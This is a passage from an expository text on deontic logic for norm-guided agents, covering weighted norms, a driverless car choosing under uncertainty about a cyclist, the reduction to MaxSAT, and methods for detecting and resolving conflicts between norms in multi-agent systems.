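Lightweight Deontic Logic adds conditional norms. O(r | e) means that r is obligatory given e, and O(r) follows once e is true. In SDL, p → O(q) is true whenever p is false. Lightweight Deontic Logic avoids this because the designer states each conditional norm explicitly, so a false condition does not make the norm true. Reasoning reduces to propositional logic, so checking satisfiability is NP-complete and checking validity is co-NP-complete.

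In a further extension, the conditions can mention agents' beliefs. A norm might require a driverless car to stay where it is if it believes there is a cyclist on its right, and a stricter norm might require this if the car cannot rule out a cyclist. The logic distinguishes the two. The paper conjectures that satisfiability with beliefs is PSPACE-complete.

To choose between decisions, the designer gives each norm a positive whole number as its weight. The agent adds up the weights of the norms that each decision would violate and picks the decision with the smallest total. If the agent's beliefs leave the total open, it assumes the worst case. In the paper's example, an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, and the car has two norms:

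- Move right if an emergency vehicle approaches (weight 1).
- Do not move right if there is a cyclist there (weight 2).

The car knows about the emergency vehicle but not whether there is a cyclist:

| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car stays where it is. If there is no cyclist, this decision is wrong given the facts but right given what the car believes.

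The two perspectives agree if the norms are "local", meaning roughly that their conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs, and if the agent's beliefs about the facts are true. In a local version of the example, the car must move right only if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. It must not move right if it cannot rule one out. A car that cannot rule out a cyclist then violates neither norm by staying, from either perspective. However, this removes the disagreement by changing the norms, and the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car.

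For local norms, a program can translate the choice in polynomial time into weighted partial MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying every hard constraint while minimizing the total weight of the unsatisfied soft constraints. The translation requires every decision open to the agent to be consistent with the model's facts and beliefs. MaxSAT solvers exist, but the problem is NP-hard, so finding a solution may still be slow. Implementing the translation and testing how well it scales remain future work.

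### Can minor breaches outweigh a grave one?

One objection to adding up weights is that many minor violations can outweigh a serious one. Suppose that moving right would hit a cyclist, which has weight 10, and that staying put would break eleven minor norms of weight 1 each, on matters such as punctuality and fuel use. The total is 10 for moving right and 11 for staying put, so the car moves right and hits the cyclist.

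*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* comes closest to a reply in stating that designers must choose weights that reflect the priorities they want. This is always possible in principle, because the list of norms is finite. With eleven minor norms of weight 1, a grave norm of weight 12 outweighs them all together. If three norms of intermediate importance are added with weight 12 each, the grave norm needs a weight of at least 48, since the others add up to 47.

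This answers the objection but brings back the problem of where a ranking comes from. The designer also has to recalculate the weights whenever somebody adds a norm. Because the agent assumes the worst case and does not use probabilities, a car with these weights will never move right while there is any possibility of a cyclist.

Weights need less care for contrary-to-duty norms. Whatever the weights, an agent that breaks both a primary duty and the secondary duty that arises from breaking it always incurs a larger penalty than one that breaks only the primary duty. In the marketplace, awarding the contract after the silence therefore incurs a larger penalty than withholding it.

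### Detecting and resolving conflicts in multi-agent systems

A designer would rather find conflicts before an agent has to choose between norms. Santos and colleagues divide detection methods into those that run at design time and those that run while the system is operating. They also distinguish direct conflicts, which are visible in the norms themselves, from indirect ones, which depend on facts about the domain. For example, "you must bid" conflicts directly with "you must not bid", but it conflicts with "you must not disclose prices" only if bidding discloses a price. Many methods also look for clashes between a prohibition and a permission, which need not force a violation.

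The methods work in several ways:

- Some pass norms down from an organisation to its roles and then to the agents in those roles, and compare what each agent ends up with.
- Others generate the possible runs of a contract and look for a state where every available move is a violation.
- A third group compares the ranges of values that two norms cover.

In an example of the last kind, an agent must deploy a sensor at a position with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45, but must not deploy it where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. The method reports a conflict where these ranges overlap, with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 15 and 40. But if any position in the required area will do, the agent can obey both norms by choosing Y = 10, so the overlap shows only that a conflict is possible.

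Some norms conflict only after certain events, so the timing of conflict checks matters. A member of a conference's programme committee must review the papers that the chair assigns, but must not review a colleague's paper. These rules conflict only when the chair assigns the member a colleague's paper. A design-time check can anticipate this, but one result in the survey shows that ensuring at design time that norms never conflict is computationally intractable for a model in which agents' actions create new norms for others.

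Most methods resolve a conflict by ranking the norms, usually according to one of the legal principles above. Others change a norm. For example, if an agent must deploy something at a position between 8 and 10 but may not deploy it anywhere from 5 up to 10, the program can shrink the prohibition to end at 8. One method draws a graph with a node for each norm and an edge for each conflict, then keeps the largest set of norms with no edges between them. Another makes the fewest possible changes to the rules of the lower-ranking of two institutions. Changing a norm suits an operator that wrote the rules, but an agent subject to two countries' laws can't amend either.

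All the detection methods that Santos and colleagues found, the latest from 2015, compare norms two at a time, so they miss some conflicts. Suppose an agent has to complete three tasks today and has time for any two of them but not all three. A pairwise check finds no conflict, because each pair of duties is compatible.

Minimising the total weight of violations handles this case, because the total covers all the norms together and the designer can exclude impossible decisions. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the agent skips the task of weight 1. If the minimum total is above zero, some violation is unavoidable, but the norms do not necessarily conflict, since a duty that the agent can no longer fulfil also adds to every total. The designer can tell the two apart by testing each norm separately, because in a conflict the agent could still obey any one of the norms if it ignored the others.
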